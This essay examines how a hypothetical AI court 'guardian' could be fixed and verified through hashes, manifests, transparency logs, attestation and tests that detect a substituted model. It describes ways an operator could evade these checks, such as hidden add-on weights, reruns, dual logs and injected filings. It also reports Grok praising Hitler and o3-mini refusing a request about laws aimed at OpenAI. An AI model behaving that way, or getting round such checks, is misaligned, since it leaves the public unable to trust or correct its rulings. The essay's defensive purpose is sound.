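Even a correct hash comparison won't reveal a change if the machine supplies a false hash. CISA's *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X* (2022), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes this weakness in one voting machine. The machine's own software produced the hash shown on its screen, so an attacker could disguise a malicious program. The agency had no evidence that anyone had exploited this in an election.

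*Examination Report on the Hart Verity Vanguard 1.0 Voting System*, by the computer scientist Andrew Appel (2025), compares several ways to check the software on a newer machine. The machine's built-in tool can catch the accidental installation of a wrong version, but an attacker could alter the tool as well. Officials can instead remove the memory card and hash the voting software on another computer. This is more reliable but takes more work, requires breaking a security seal, and misses a corrupted operating system unless they hash that too. None of the methods detects a change to the BIOS, the software that starts the machine.

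Appel therefore wants officials to audit a random sample of paper ballots by hand, which can correct a wrong result no matter what software the machines ran. Constitutional rulings have no equivalent of the paper ballot, so the public would need some other proof that the guardian's published weights produced a particular ruling.

### Slot machines that refuse to start

Nevada's rules for gambling machines attach an automatic consequence to a failed hash check. Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026), a machine must check its programs every time it powers on and refuse to run an invalid one. After a failed check, the machine stays unplayable until an operator intervenes. Games that run from a central server must repeat the check at least every 24 hours and keep the results for 90 days. The Board's *Nevada Gaming Device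 Approval Status Database* (2008) announced a downloadable program that lets the public hash a copy of a game's software and look up whether the state has approved it.

A guardian's servers could likewise refuse to load weights with the wrong hash. This would stop an accidental upgrade or a technician acting alone, but not an agency that controls the servers, which could replace the checking software along with the weights. Nevada's standard protects the checking software only against unauthorised changes.

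For checks on demand, the Nevada standard still requires SHA-1, a 160-bit hash function for which researchers produced a collision in 2017. A manufacturer is in much the same position as the guardian's selectors, since it could prepare two files with the same hash before submitting one for approval. The standard also requires HMAC SHA-1, which mixes a key into the hash. If the inspector chooses a fresh key each time, two files prepared to share an ordinary SHA-1 hash will almost certainly give different results. The republic's panel could take a simpler precaution and publish hashes from two unrelated functions, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3, so that a forger would have to defeat both.

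Hashing does not help if the inspector is the one cheating. Ronald Harris was one of five people who reviewed electronic games for the Nevada Gaming Control Board. Investigators found that he and an accomplice stole thousands of dollars from Las Vegas casinos between 1993 and 1995, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Former Control Board worker, ‘Fixer’ and a woman are in ‘Black Book’*. The Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheat accomplice enters guilty plea* reports that he allegedly wrote a program to plant a cheat in slot-machine chips, and that he pleaded guilty to four counts.

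Harris was also arrested in New Jersey after an accomplice won $100,000 at keno, a game in which players guess numbers that a computer will draw. Police said Harris had used the game's source code to predict the numbers. Regulators could see the code, which was kept confidential even from the casinos that bought such games.

### Publishing the weights or only their hash

The panel could publish only the hash, which reveals practically nothing about the weights. The vendor would keep its trade secret but still could not pass off a different file later. But recomputing the hash requires the kind of privileged access to the file that Harris had, and everyone else has to trust the people who have it.

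If the panel publishes the weights as well, any citizen with enough storage can recompute the hash. Running a model with a trillion weights takes expensive hardware, but universities, newspapers and opposition parties could rent it to rerun old cases or look for a topic on which the guardian's answers are strangely lenient.

Publication also puts copies beyond the government's reach, which matters because nobody can rebuild a lost file from its hash. Ku and Siddiqui report that 22 commercial models were retired a median of 16.4 months after release. They also gave one model and its host's recommended replacement the same 50 approve-or-decline cases, and the replacement reversed 19 of the decisions, although the two models ran with different settings. If a vendor deleted the guardian, a substitute might also decide many cases differently, and the published hash would only show that it was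 a substitute.

The main argument for keeping the weights secret is that litigants with their own copy could try thousands of versions of a filing and submit the one that wins. Foreign governments could search for weaknesses in the same way, and the panel could never recall the weights once they were released. But selectors who have a private copy can already do all this, so secrecy would leave the advantage to the people in power. Appel argues that election security shouldn't depend on keeping voting software secret, because software on tens of thousands of machines will leak. A guardian would run on far fewer machines, so its weights might stay secret for longer, but many people would have reason to steal them.

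As a compromise, the panel could give complete copies to institutions that distrust each other, such as the main opposition party, the highest court and a foreign university. Each would check the hash on the first day, and the panel would publish the weights when the guardian's term ended. This limits rehearsal to a few organisations, but the public would have to trust them for three years.

Immediate publication looks better for a guardian that rules only on presidential term limits, because the government is the party most likely to cheat and a clear rule leaves less room for persuasive wording than a phrase such as "cruel punishment". A guardian with a wider remit would be more vulnerable to rehearsed arguments, so the compromise might suit it better. Under either arrangement, the agency could still keep the genuine file ready for inspection and use a different one to decide cases.

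## Can the system prompt and the rest of the software be fixed too?

Even if the agency runs the genuine weights file, its software still controls what text the model reads and what happens to the model's output, so two guardians with identical weights can give different rulings.

The New York Times ran a version of this experiment in 2025 on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through the interface for programmers, adding system prompts xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under a mid-May prompt, but named the left under a July prompt that asked for "politically incorrect" answers. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved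 the answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version without those prompts gave more neutral answers, similar to ChatGPT's and Gemini's.

### Nine components besides the weights

The republic's guardian could have nine other components that affect its rulings.

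| Component | What a change could do in the term-limit case | Can an inspector hash it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | One new sentence tells the model to favour the voters' right to choose | Yes, as a text file |
| Document retrieval | The search program ranks the main precedent against the president too low for the model to read it | Yes, both the collection and the program |
| Tools, such as web search | The model finds a ministry's statement and treats it as an authority | The program, but not the live web |
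| Memory (notes kept from earlier cases) | A planted note records that partial terms don't count | Only afresh after every case |
| Sampling settings | More randomness gives the president a better chance in each run | Yes, once someone writes them in a file |
| Numerical precision | Coarser rounding tips a close decision | The setting, but not the chip |
| Add-on weights | A small extra file makes the model lenient towards presidents | Yes, if the inspector knows it exists |
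| Input and output filters | A filter blocks the ruling, and the president stands anyway | Yes |
| Summarising model | The summary leaves out how long the president served as acting president | Yes, with its own weights and prompt |

Tools can cause trouble even if nobody intends it. In July 2025, Grok 4 sometimes searched the social network X for Musk's posts before answering questions about controversial topics, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded in *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"*. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. A guardian with web access might look up the president's views on term limits in the same way.

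The effects of filters are hard to tell apart from those of training. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini refused to suggest laws that could inspire a new one aimed at large technology companies like OpenAI. When asked the same question about Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, the model suggested the EU's Digital Markets Act. The paper treats the refusal as an example of output filtering, but the model's training could also have caused it.

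Sampling settings control how the software chooses each word from the probabilities the model gives it. Suppose only two words are possible at the decisive point, and the model gives a 5 per cent chance to the one that lets the president stand. The temperature setting can change these odds. At temperature 1 they stay at 1 to 19. At temperature T they become 1 to 19^(1/T), so at temperature 2 the president's chance rises to about 19 per cent. At temperatures near zero, the software almost always picks the likelier word.

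Randomness also lets the agency rerun the case until it gets the ruling it wants. If it ran the case 20 times in private at temperature 1, it would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one ruling for the president, which it could then publish. The panel could prevent this by setting the temperature to zero. It could also fix the seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices, before each case.

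Even at temperature zero, answers can vary, because chips round numbers as they calculate. To three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the chip adds from left to right, since each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. The order may differ between chips, or on the same chip under a different workload. This changes the answer only when two words are almost equally likely. Operators also store weights with fewer digits to save memory, and their software can do this after an inspector has hashed the full file.

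Add-on weights are the most useful of these components to a dishonest agency. Low-rank adaptation, a common form of fine-tuning, leaves the original file untouched and puts the changes in a separate one. This second file can be small because it stores each change as two thin grids of numbers, whose product is added to the original weights. For a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, or 100 million numbers, the thin grids could be 10,000 by 8 and 8 by 10,000, or 160,000 numbers in total. The agency could train such a file on judgments that presidents win and load it alongside the genuine weights, whose hash would still match.

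### Grok in February and May 2025

In February 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 3, a user asked it to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and to show its instructions. Euronews (2025) reported that the reply revealed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk and President Donald Trump spread misinformation, and later confirmed that xAI had removed the instruction.

Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI reversed it after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should because the prompts were public. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) adds that reviewers had reportedly missed the change before a larger update went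 live.

The second incident began at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Users had asked about a baseball player's salary and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, among other things, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI said someone had changed the prompt to direct a specific response on a political topic, and had circumvented the company's review process.

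xAI made three promises, which VentureBeat reprinted in full. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review. It would also set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed. It did not say who had made the change, exactly what the new text was, or how it had got past review.

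Users noticed both changes because the effects were crude. The February instruction was visible to anyone who asked, and the May one produced replies about South Africa to questions about wrestling. A sentence in the system prompt that affected only term-limit cases would attract much less attention.

### Did the published prompts match the chatbot?

The new system failed within two months. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison first suspected a line in the published prompt that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. xAI investigated and blamed different text, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts.

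xAI said an update to other code had inserted old instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The fault was "independent of the underlying language model", in the company's words, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes. If that is right, a check of the weights would have found nothing wrong, and so would a reading of the published prompt. Willison noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, and recommended that it update automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

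There had been an earlier sign that Grok's answers depended on more than the prompt. In April, Grok stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that xAI might have fine-tuned the model or adjusted its output probabilities. The evidence was a handful of test questions, and new search results might also explain the shift.

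xAI did publish some later changes. *Who Controls the Conversation* (2026), a study of users' attitudes to system prompts, reproduces edits from one week in July 2025, including an instruction that answers must not rest on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. But updates then became rarer. In late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page gave 2 September as the date of the last one. About a year after the repository opened, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a listing on a site that tracks software projects, put the latest change six months earlier. xAI may have stopped changing the prompt or stopped publishing the changes, and outsiders can't tell which.

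### What other companies publish

Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024 and logs changes to them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The published prompts omit descriptions of Claude's tools, and the policy doesn't cover the API. The institute found no similar openness about the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI company that published the prompts for its chat products.

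Anthropic's record also shows how often a prompt changes while the model's name stays the same. On 19 November 2025, Anthropic added a passage to the prompts of two models already in use, saying that Claude could insist on kindness from rude users. Willison turned the archive into dated files so that anyone could see which words had changed between versions. A guardian's prompt would also need dated versions that anyone could compare.

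An EU code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to include the system prompt in their reports on a model, but outside researchers rely largely on leaks. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) collected 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 vendors and found that they contained mostly operating instructions and much less about values or refusals. *AISPA* (2026), an audit that used similar collections, could not confirm that leaked prompts matched those in use, although separate copies of the same prompt were largely consistent.

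### One model name, many configurations

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) tested whether a dated model name is a firmer commitment than a published prompt, as it appears to be. They call a name stable over a set of occasions if it leads to the same configuration each time. A configuration includes the weights, prompts, retrieval, tools, filters, settings, software and hardware. If the name isn't stable, a test result can be true of the system tested without being evidence about the one that decides a later case.

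Their main example of a change that left the public name the same is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, also without changing the name.

For the test, they used the system fingerprint, a code OpenAI attached to each answer to identify the configuration behind it. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names in batches of 100, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. All requests came from one account at one internet address. This gave 11,600 fingerprints per name, or 69,600 in all.

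Every name had more than one fingerprint. The most stable, a GPT-4o version dated May 2024, had 37, and the most common one appeared on 18.8 per cent of its answers. The undated name GPT-4.1 had 223, and the most common one appeared on 7.2 per cent of its answers, so two randomly chosen GPT-4.1 answers would share a fingerprint at most about 7 per cent of the time.

These figures show that the system behind a model name changes constantly, but they don't show that the answers changed, because Ristea and Mavroudis counted fingerprints and did not compare what the models wrote. OpenAI has never explained exactly what a fingerprint covers, so a new one might mean only that a different server handled the request. OpenAI now calls the feature deprecated, and its newer interface omits it.

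Ristea and Mavroudis propose two remedies. Special hardware could sign each answer together with a record of the configuration, but this needs the provider's cooperation. Outsiders could instead send test questions regularly and look for changes. A provider that knew the questions could tune a new version to answer them as the old one did, so Ristea and Mavroudis recommend keeping some questions secret and replacing them over time. For the republic, the study is mainly a warning against renting a guardian by name from a vendor's cloud service.

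### A complete manifest

The panel would write all the settings into files and hash every file. A manifest would list every component that determines a ruling, along with its hash. The panel would then hash the manifest and publish the result in the official gazette, so that one short string covers the whole guardian.

The list needs a rule that loading anything not on it counts as a breach. Otherwise the agency could keep every listed file intact and load an add-on, or insert extra instructions as xAI's old code did. The guardian's computer should start from an empty state and load only the listed files, and inspectors should look for extra files as well as altered ones. Programs need another check because inspectors read source code, while chips run a compiled version. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same bytes, so outsiders can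 confirm that the compiled version matches the source.

Hashing a prompt file is also not enough if the software adds to it. The files xAI publishes are templates with blanks that its software fills in. Willison found that GPT-5 received the current date from a hidden prompt even when he supplied his own system prompt. The agency should therefore record and hash the complete text that the model reads in each case, including anything the vendor adds. It can do this only on machines where inspectors can see everything.

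A long manifest will produce harmless mismatches, as the copyright image did on the Texas voting machines, and officials may get used to waiving them. The best protection is to have fewer components. A guardian that handles only term-limit cases needs no web search or memory, and if its model can read a whole case file, it needs no summariser. Chips are harder because nobody can hash one, but the manifest can name the exact type and the agency can buy spares for the three-year term. Keeping the guardian off the internet would reduce the need for security updates but probably not eliminate it.

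### New cases need new material

Nobody can fix the facts of future cases in advance. Parliament will also pass new statutes, voters may amend the constitution, and the guardian's own rulings will become precedents. The panel can fix the rule for admitting this material and list in the manifest the program that applies that rule.

For the republic, the rule could admit every constitutional amendment and relevant statute as printed in the official gazette, every earlier ruling by the guardian, and filings from both sides, with the same length limit for each. At 40 cases a year and 2,000 words a ruling, three years of precedents come to 240,000 words, which the largest current models can read at once. The guardian could read every precedent in date order, without a search program that might omit one.

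Both sides should see the assembled file before the guardian does and be able to object to omissions. If a rule admitted whatever material the agency chose as "relevant", the president's appointees would regain much of the power the freeze took from them. Selectors could still influence which disputes reach the guardian, which is a separate problem.

Filings may also contain instructions to the model, which language models sometimes follow. The admission program can label filings as argument, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The president's party could also pass a statute under which an interrupted term doesn't count. Passing it would at least be a public act, and the fixed prompt could include a rule that the constitution overrides ordinary statutes.

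### What a fixed prompt is worth

A prompt has a great advantage over weights because citizens can read it. A voter can read 300 words and object to a sentence about the right to choose, whereas nobody can find the weights that favour the president by looking through a trillion numbers. The operating instructions that fill most commercial prompts could go in a separate file, so that an important legal instruction doesn't get lost among them.

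But reading a prompt doesn't reveal its effect. "It's not like these language models precisely understand their system prompts," Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). One of the lines xAI blamed in July was an instruction for Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. Few readers would have thought that instruction dangerous.

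Musk, by contrast, said he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok's politics through the prompt, and he blamed the underlying model for his failure, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a small change to the prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism. A prompt that is harmless with one model may therefore be disastrous with another.

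xAI found the lines it blamed through experiments that included ablation, which means removing parts of the prompt and running it again. The panel could do this before the freeze. With ten sentences and 200 test cases, it would run every case once with the full prompt and once without each sentence, or 2,200 runs in all. It could then publish how many rulings each sentence changed, and an apparently harmless line that reversed term-limit cases would stand out. The results would apply only to the weights used in the test, so the panel would have to repeat the whole exercise if the vendor put a newer model behind the same prompt.

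## How can the public tell which version decided a case?

A published manifest shows what the guardian should consist of. A citizen who reads a ruling in month 20 also needs to know which versions have officially been in force and whether one of them produced the ruling. A version registry, a public record of every official version and its dates, provides the first piece of information. Showing that a listed version produced a particular ruling requires further evidence, because the agency could keep a perfect registry and still decide a case using something not listed in it.

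### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

The best-known model for such a registry comes from web security. When a browser opens a bank's website, it relies on a certificate, a signed file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* describes how attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, in 2011 and obtained at least 531 fraudulent certificates. Someone used one of them to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. DigiNotar had known of the breach for more than a month. It had no complete record of the fraudulent certificates, so nobody may ever know how many there were.

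Google's response was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested, and browsers refuse certificates that are not in them. An attacker may still obtain a false certificate, but browsers won't accept it unless it is logged, where the website's owner can find it. Similarly, a registry would not prevent retuning of the guardian, but a retuned version would have to appear there publicly before anyone accepted its rulings.

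Each log is a hash tree, like the one that lets an inspector check part of a weights file. This tree keeps growing, though, and the operator signs the new root after adding entries. The same kind of proof shows that an entry is in the log, and it stays short even as the log grows. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for logging what AI agents do, cites a design that needs only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

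The operator must also prove that it has only added entries and never changed old ones. Write H(a, b) for the hash of a and b joined together, and suppose the registry has four entries with hashes h1 to h4. Its root is R4 = H(H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4)). After two more entries, the root is R6 = H(R4, H(h5, h6)). An outsider who kept R4 needs only H(h5, h6) to recompute R6 and confirm that the first four entries are unaltered. If the operator had changed the second entry, the left half of the tree would no longer give R4, unless the operator had broken the hash function to find a replacement that did.

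This works only if outsiders keep the old roots. An operator who held the only copy of R4 could rewrite the log and compute new roots to match. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a log of signed manifests for AI tools, and for this reason its guarantee depends on sending roots outside the system.

A dishonest operator could also keep two logs, showing journalists one that lists only the original guardian and the electoral commission another that includes the retuned version. Each log would pass every check described so far. Laurie calls detecting this the one task in the system that is not straightforward, and suggests that browsers and websites swap recent roots as they connect, which would eventually reveal that there are two versions of the log.

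A small registry can use witnesses instead. A witness is an outside body that countersigns a new root only after checking that the root extends the last one the witness signed. Suppose there are five witnesses and nobody accepts a root without four countersignatures. Two conflicting roots would need eight countersignatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. Anyone who obtained both roots could prove the fraud, since the operator's signature would be on each. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable records of chatbot conversations, treats incompatible histories in such a log as a typical sign of deliberate deception.

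The republic's registry would hold only about 120 rulings from a three-year term and, if nobody retunes the guardian, a single version. Laurie mentions that people could check a log by downloading all of it and comparing copies, but rejects this for the web because it wastes bandwidth and storage. It is practical for 120 rulings. The official gazette could print every root, and libraries that keep the gazette would become witnesses without special software.

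The republic can also avoid a compromise that the web had to make. Certificate authorities would not wait for a log to update, so the log gives them a signed promise to add the certificate later. Laurie expected the permitted delay to run from hours to a couple of days, and warned that a log taking part in a fraud would use all of it. Because a constitutional court can wait, the registry could list each version before that version hears any case, no matter who has the power to approve it.

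Somebody still has to read the log. The Certificate Transparency project says that anyone can run a monitor, which is software that watches for new entries. In the republic, the opposition parties would have an obvious reason to run one.

### Apple's log of AI software

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes an AI service built around such a log. Apple introduced the service in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. The company records a hash of all the server code in a public append-only log, and promises to publish the software within 90 days so that researchers can inspect it. A user's phone encrypts each request so that only servers running logged software can read it.

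Apple wants to assure users that nobody, including its own staff, can see their data. A phone can withhold that data from an unlogged server, but the filings in a constitutional case are usually public, so the agency could feed them to any model. The republic would instead have to restrict which of the guardian's rulings take effect. A law could make a ruling void unless the registry contains a matching entry, and the electoral commission would then have to keep the president off the ballot. Unlike phones and browsers, which refuse automatically, an electoral commission can be put under pressure.

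Another of Apple's protections would not work for the guardian. Requests reach Apple's servers without the user's identity, through a relay that another company runs, so someone who has compromised one server cannot steer a particular person's requests to it. The president's appointees would want to steer one case out of 40 in this way, and that case cannot be hidden from the guardian's operator because the filings name the president.

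In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel and NVIDIA chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware involved. A root of trust is the key or chip that a chain of signatures ultimately depends on. For components that could leak user data if compromised, at least two independent vendors must provide it, so a forger would have to defeat both. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over a summer preview.

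Apple's devices still trust only software that Apple has approved. The log shows outsiders what the company is running but gives them no say in it.

### What legal registers record

Governments have also started registers of AI systems, but mainly to tell people that a system exists. The EU AI Act's *Annex VIII* lists what the provider of a high-risk system must enter in an EU database, including the provider's name, the system's trade name and purpose, a "basic and concise" account of its inputs and logic, and whether it is still in service. There is no field for a hash. The closest entry is any "additional unambiguous reference" that makes the system traceable, and a version number would presumably satisfy that.

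Providers must keep their entries up to date, but the annex does not require them to preserve earlier ones. A ministry that retuned its guardian every month might not have to change its entry, as long as the stated purpose and basic logic stayed the same.

The Act treats AI that helps courts interpret and apply the law as high-risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says that the rules for this group of systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed both sets of rules. However, Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* reports that the duty to register still formally applies from 2 August 2026.

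Under the EU AI Act (2024), entries for law enforcement, migration and border control systems will go into a secure section of the database that only the European Commission and national authorities can read. An entry for a court's system would be public.

National registers are similar. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register and the records that British departments publish under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mostly describe what a system does, who is responsible for it and what data it uses. For any of these registers to serve as a version registry, each entry would need to include the manifest's hash and the dates that version was in force, and outsiders would need to keep the old roots.

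### Tying a ruling to an entry

Each ruling needs a record of the version that produced it. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes such a record for agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. Each evaluation would come with a signed bundle containing the time, the output, and hashes of the application as submitted, the cleaned-up text that the model read, and the model together with its instructions. A transparency log would hold the approved configuration so that the agency could not redefine it afterwards.

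In the republic, the parties have copies of their own filings and could check those hashes. If the agency had dropped a page from the opposition's brief, the hash would not match. The registry should record the hash of the case file before the guardian reads it, because otherwise the agency could try several versions of the file in private and log the one that gave the result it wanted. Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest in letting the agency keep the approved manifest, and would prefer an independent custodian.

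The hash of the model is the hardest part of the bundle to trust, because an agency that fills in this field itself can enter the expected hash no matter which model it ran. Four kinds of evidence could support the entry.

| Method | What it shows | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running the case | The registered version gives the same ruling | Access to the weights, and repeatable computation |
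| Attestation | A chip loaded the registered files | The chip's maker, and nobody tampering with the machine |
| Proof of inference | The ruling follows from the registered weights | An agency that cooperates, and often a great deal of computing |
| Statistical test | The system's answers resemble the registered version's | Many answers, and an operator who cannot recognise the test |

### Re-running the case

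If the weights, the manifest and the complete text of the case are public, anyone with suitable computers can run the case again. If the result matches, the registered guardian would have ruled the same way, whatever the agency did. No other method can establish this regardless of the agency's conduct without a mathematical proof.

A newspaper could afford to re-run the guardian's rulings. The official guide to Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion weights, gives 16 high-end chips as the smallest installation for long texts (cited in Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Ventor-QTest*). If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the installation costs $48 an hour. Re-running a year's 40 rulings would then cost about $1,900, even if each took an hour.

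Repeating a ruling is difficult because chips can round differently, so two untampered runs may diverge at a single word and end in different rulings. One remedy is to fix the computation completely by running one case at a time on a named type of chip, with software that always adds numbers in the same order. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to score text with models of about 30 billion weights, and gets results identical to the last bit. It scores existing text instead of writing new text, but both tasks rely on the same calculation at each word. A guardian split across 16 chips would have more places where the order of addition could vary.

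The other remedy allows for rounding differences. The auditor feeds the published ruling back into the model and checks whether each word was the model's first choice or so close behind that rounding could explain it. If the manifest sets the temperature to zero, every word should pass. A retuned guardian that reached the opposite conclusion must have departed from the original at some word, and the auditor would see this unless the original scored the two options almost equally. An agency could try to exploit these near-ties by always choosing the word that helped the president, so the auditor should also report how often the ruling relied on them.

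The agency would also have to publish the model's working notes, because many current models write at length before they answer, and the final ruling depends on what they wrote.

Outsiders should re-run every ruling, ideally before it takes effect, because a sample could easily miss one made by an altered version. If an altered version decided one of the year's 40 cases, an auditor who re-runs ten at random has a 25 per cent chance of including it. To reach 95 per cent, the auditor would have to re-run 38, and at these prices there is no reason to sample. If one outsider reports a mismatch, others can repeat the computation in public, which would also expose a party that made a false report to delay a ruling.

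### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about which software it has loaded. In Bicakci's design, the processor hashes the program, the weights and the instructions as the machine starts, then signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The signed statement includes a random number the inspector has just supplied, so the agency can't reuse an old one. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved manifest. A new key, created inside protected memory, then signs the output so nobody can alter it unnoticed.

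Attestation is attractive if the vendor insists on secrecy, because outsiders do not need to see the weights. It also adds little overhead. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of AI services, reports that protected mode on one generation of NVIDIA chips adds less than 7 per cent overhead for most queries.

People with physical access to a machine have defeated hardware attestation, and the selectors may have that access. Bicakci warns that a state with detailed knowledge of a processor might manage a forgery that an ordinary attacker could not. To guard against attackers who can reach its servers, Apple takes high-resolution images of each machine's components before sealing it, fits a switch that detects tampering, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when machines arrive at the data centre.

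Apple is trying to keep strangers away from its machines, but in the republic the president's appointees run the building that houses them. Parliament could give custody of the machines to someone else. It could also require the same ruling from two machines that have chips from different makers and are kept by institutions that distrust each other. Bicakci recommends a mix of chip vendors for high-stakes decisions.

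### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof can remove the need to trust the chip. The agency commits to the model's weights in advance, then proves that a ruling is the correct output of those weights without revealing them. Anyone can check the proof, and forging one should be infeasible even for the machine's owner.

According to Zhou and colleagues, a system called zkLLM produces such proofs for models of up to 13 billion weights in less than 15 minutes each. A guardian with a trillion weights would be about 77 times larger. If the time grew in proportion, a proof would take around 19 hours, or longer for a long case file. Bicakci considers such proofs impractical for grant agencies, which process thousands of applications. A court with 40 cases a year could wait a week for each proof, but nobody appears to have produced one for a model this large.

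Lighter methods give up some certainty for speed. TOPLOC, which Zhou and colleagues also review, has the operator publish compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. A verifier can use them to detect a change of model, prompt or numerical precision, while tolerating harmless rounding. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also has the operator commit to internal values, which a verifier tests against the registered weights. The paper considers an operator who takes the answer from a different model and then invents internal values to fit the registered one. Dishonest selectors would have good reason to try this, so the republic should want strong evidence that this attack fails before relying on a lighter method.

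If the weights are public, re-running gives much the same assurance as a proof with far less computing. Proofs are most valuable for a guardian whose weights have to stay secret.

### Tests that look only at the answers

An auditor can run statistical tests without the operator's help. Researchers developed these tests so that customers of AI services could check whether a company is supplying the model it advertises. In model equality testing, an auditor collects answers from the service and from the genuine weights, and calculates whether both sets could have come from the same source. Zhou and colleagues report that the test, with about ten samples per question, detected various kinds of alteration with a median success rate of 77.4 per cent. In mid-2024, it showed that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave different answers from Meta's own weights.

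Mei and colleagues try to detect when a company sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Their method calculates how unlikely each answer would be from the advertised model, adjusts for differences in settings that affect the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain very unlikely. It raises an alarm if the count exceeds what honest services produce. When a different model had written 10 per cent of 200 answers, the method detected this at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged the honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. A test costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes on one chip.

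These results are impressive for a commercial service, but they are of little use to the republic. One altered ruling in 40 is 2.5 per cent, and the lowest rate Mei and colleagues tried was 5 per cent. At that rate, detection with 200 answers ranged from zero to 96 per cent, depending on the substitute. At 40 rulings a year, the guardian would need five years to write 200. The method also allows five to eight odd answers per 200 before raising an alarm, because services that make no substitutions still produce a few. A single altered ruling therefore could not trigger it, however strange the text.

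The method also works poorly when the substitute is closely related to the original model. In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform and writing long answers. The detection rate never exceeded 7 per cent, even when the old model wrote a quarter of 400 answers. A guardian fine-tuned on one constitutional question would probably resemble the original more closely than an earlier release does.

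*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models from one-word answers. When asked many times for a random number between 1 and 100, each model gives certain numbers more often than others, and the pattern works as a fingerprint. Bruckner collected fingerprints from 165 models, using ten such questions in four languages, at a cost of 21 cents per model. When the test is set to reject genuine models as often as it accepts impostors, both error rates are 7.3 per cent with the full set of questions and 10.6 per cent with about 120 queries. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the genuine model for comparison. The impostors in this experiment were different models, though, and a guardian retuned to favour presidents could easily produce the same pattern of numbers as before.

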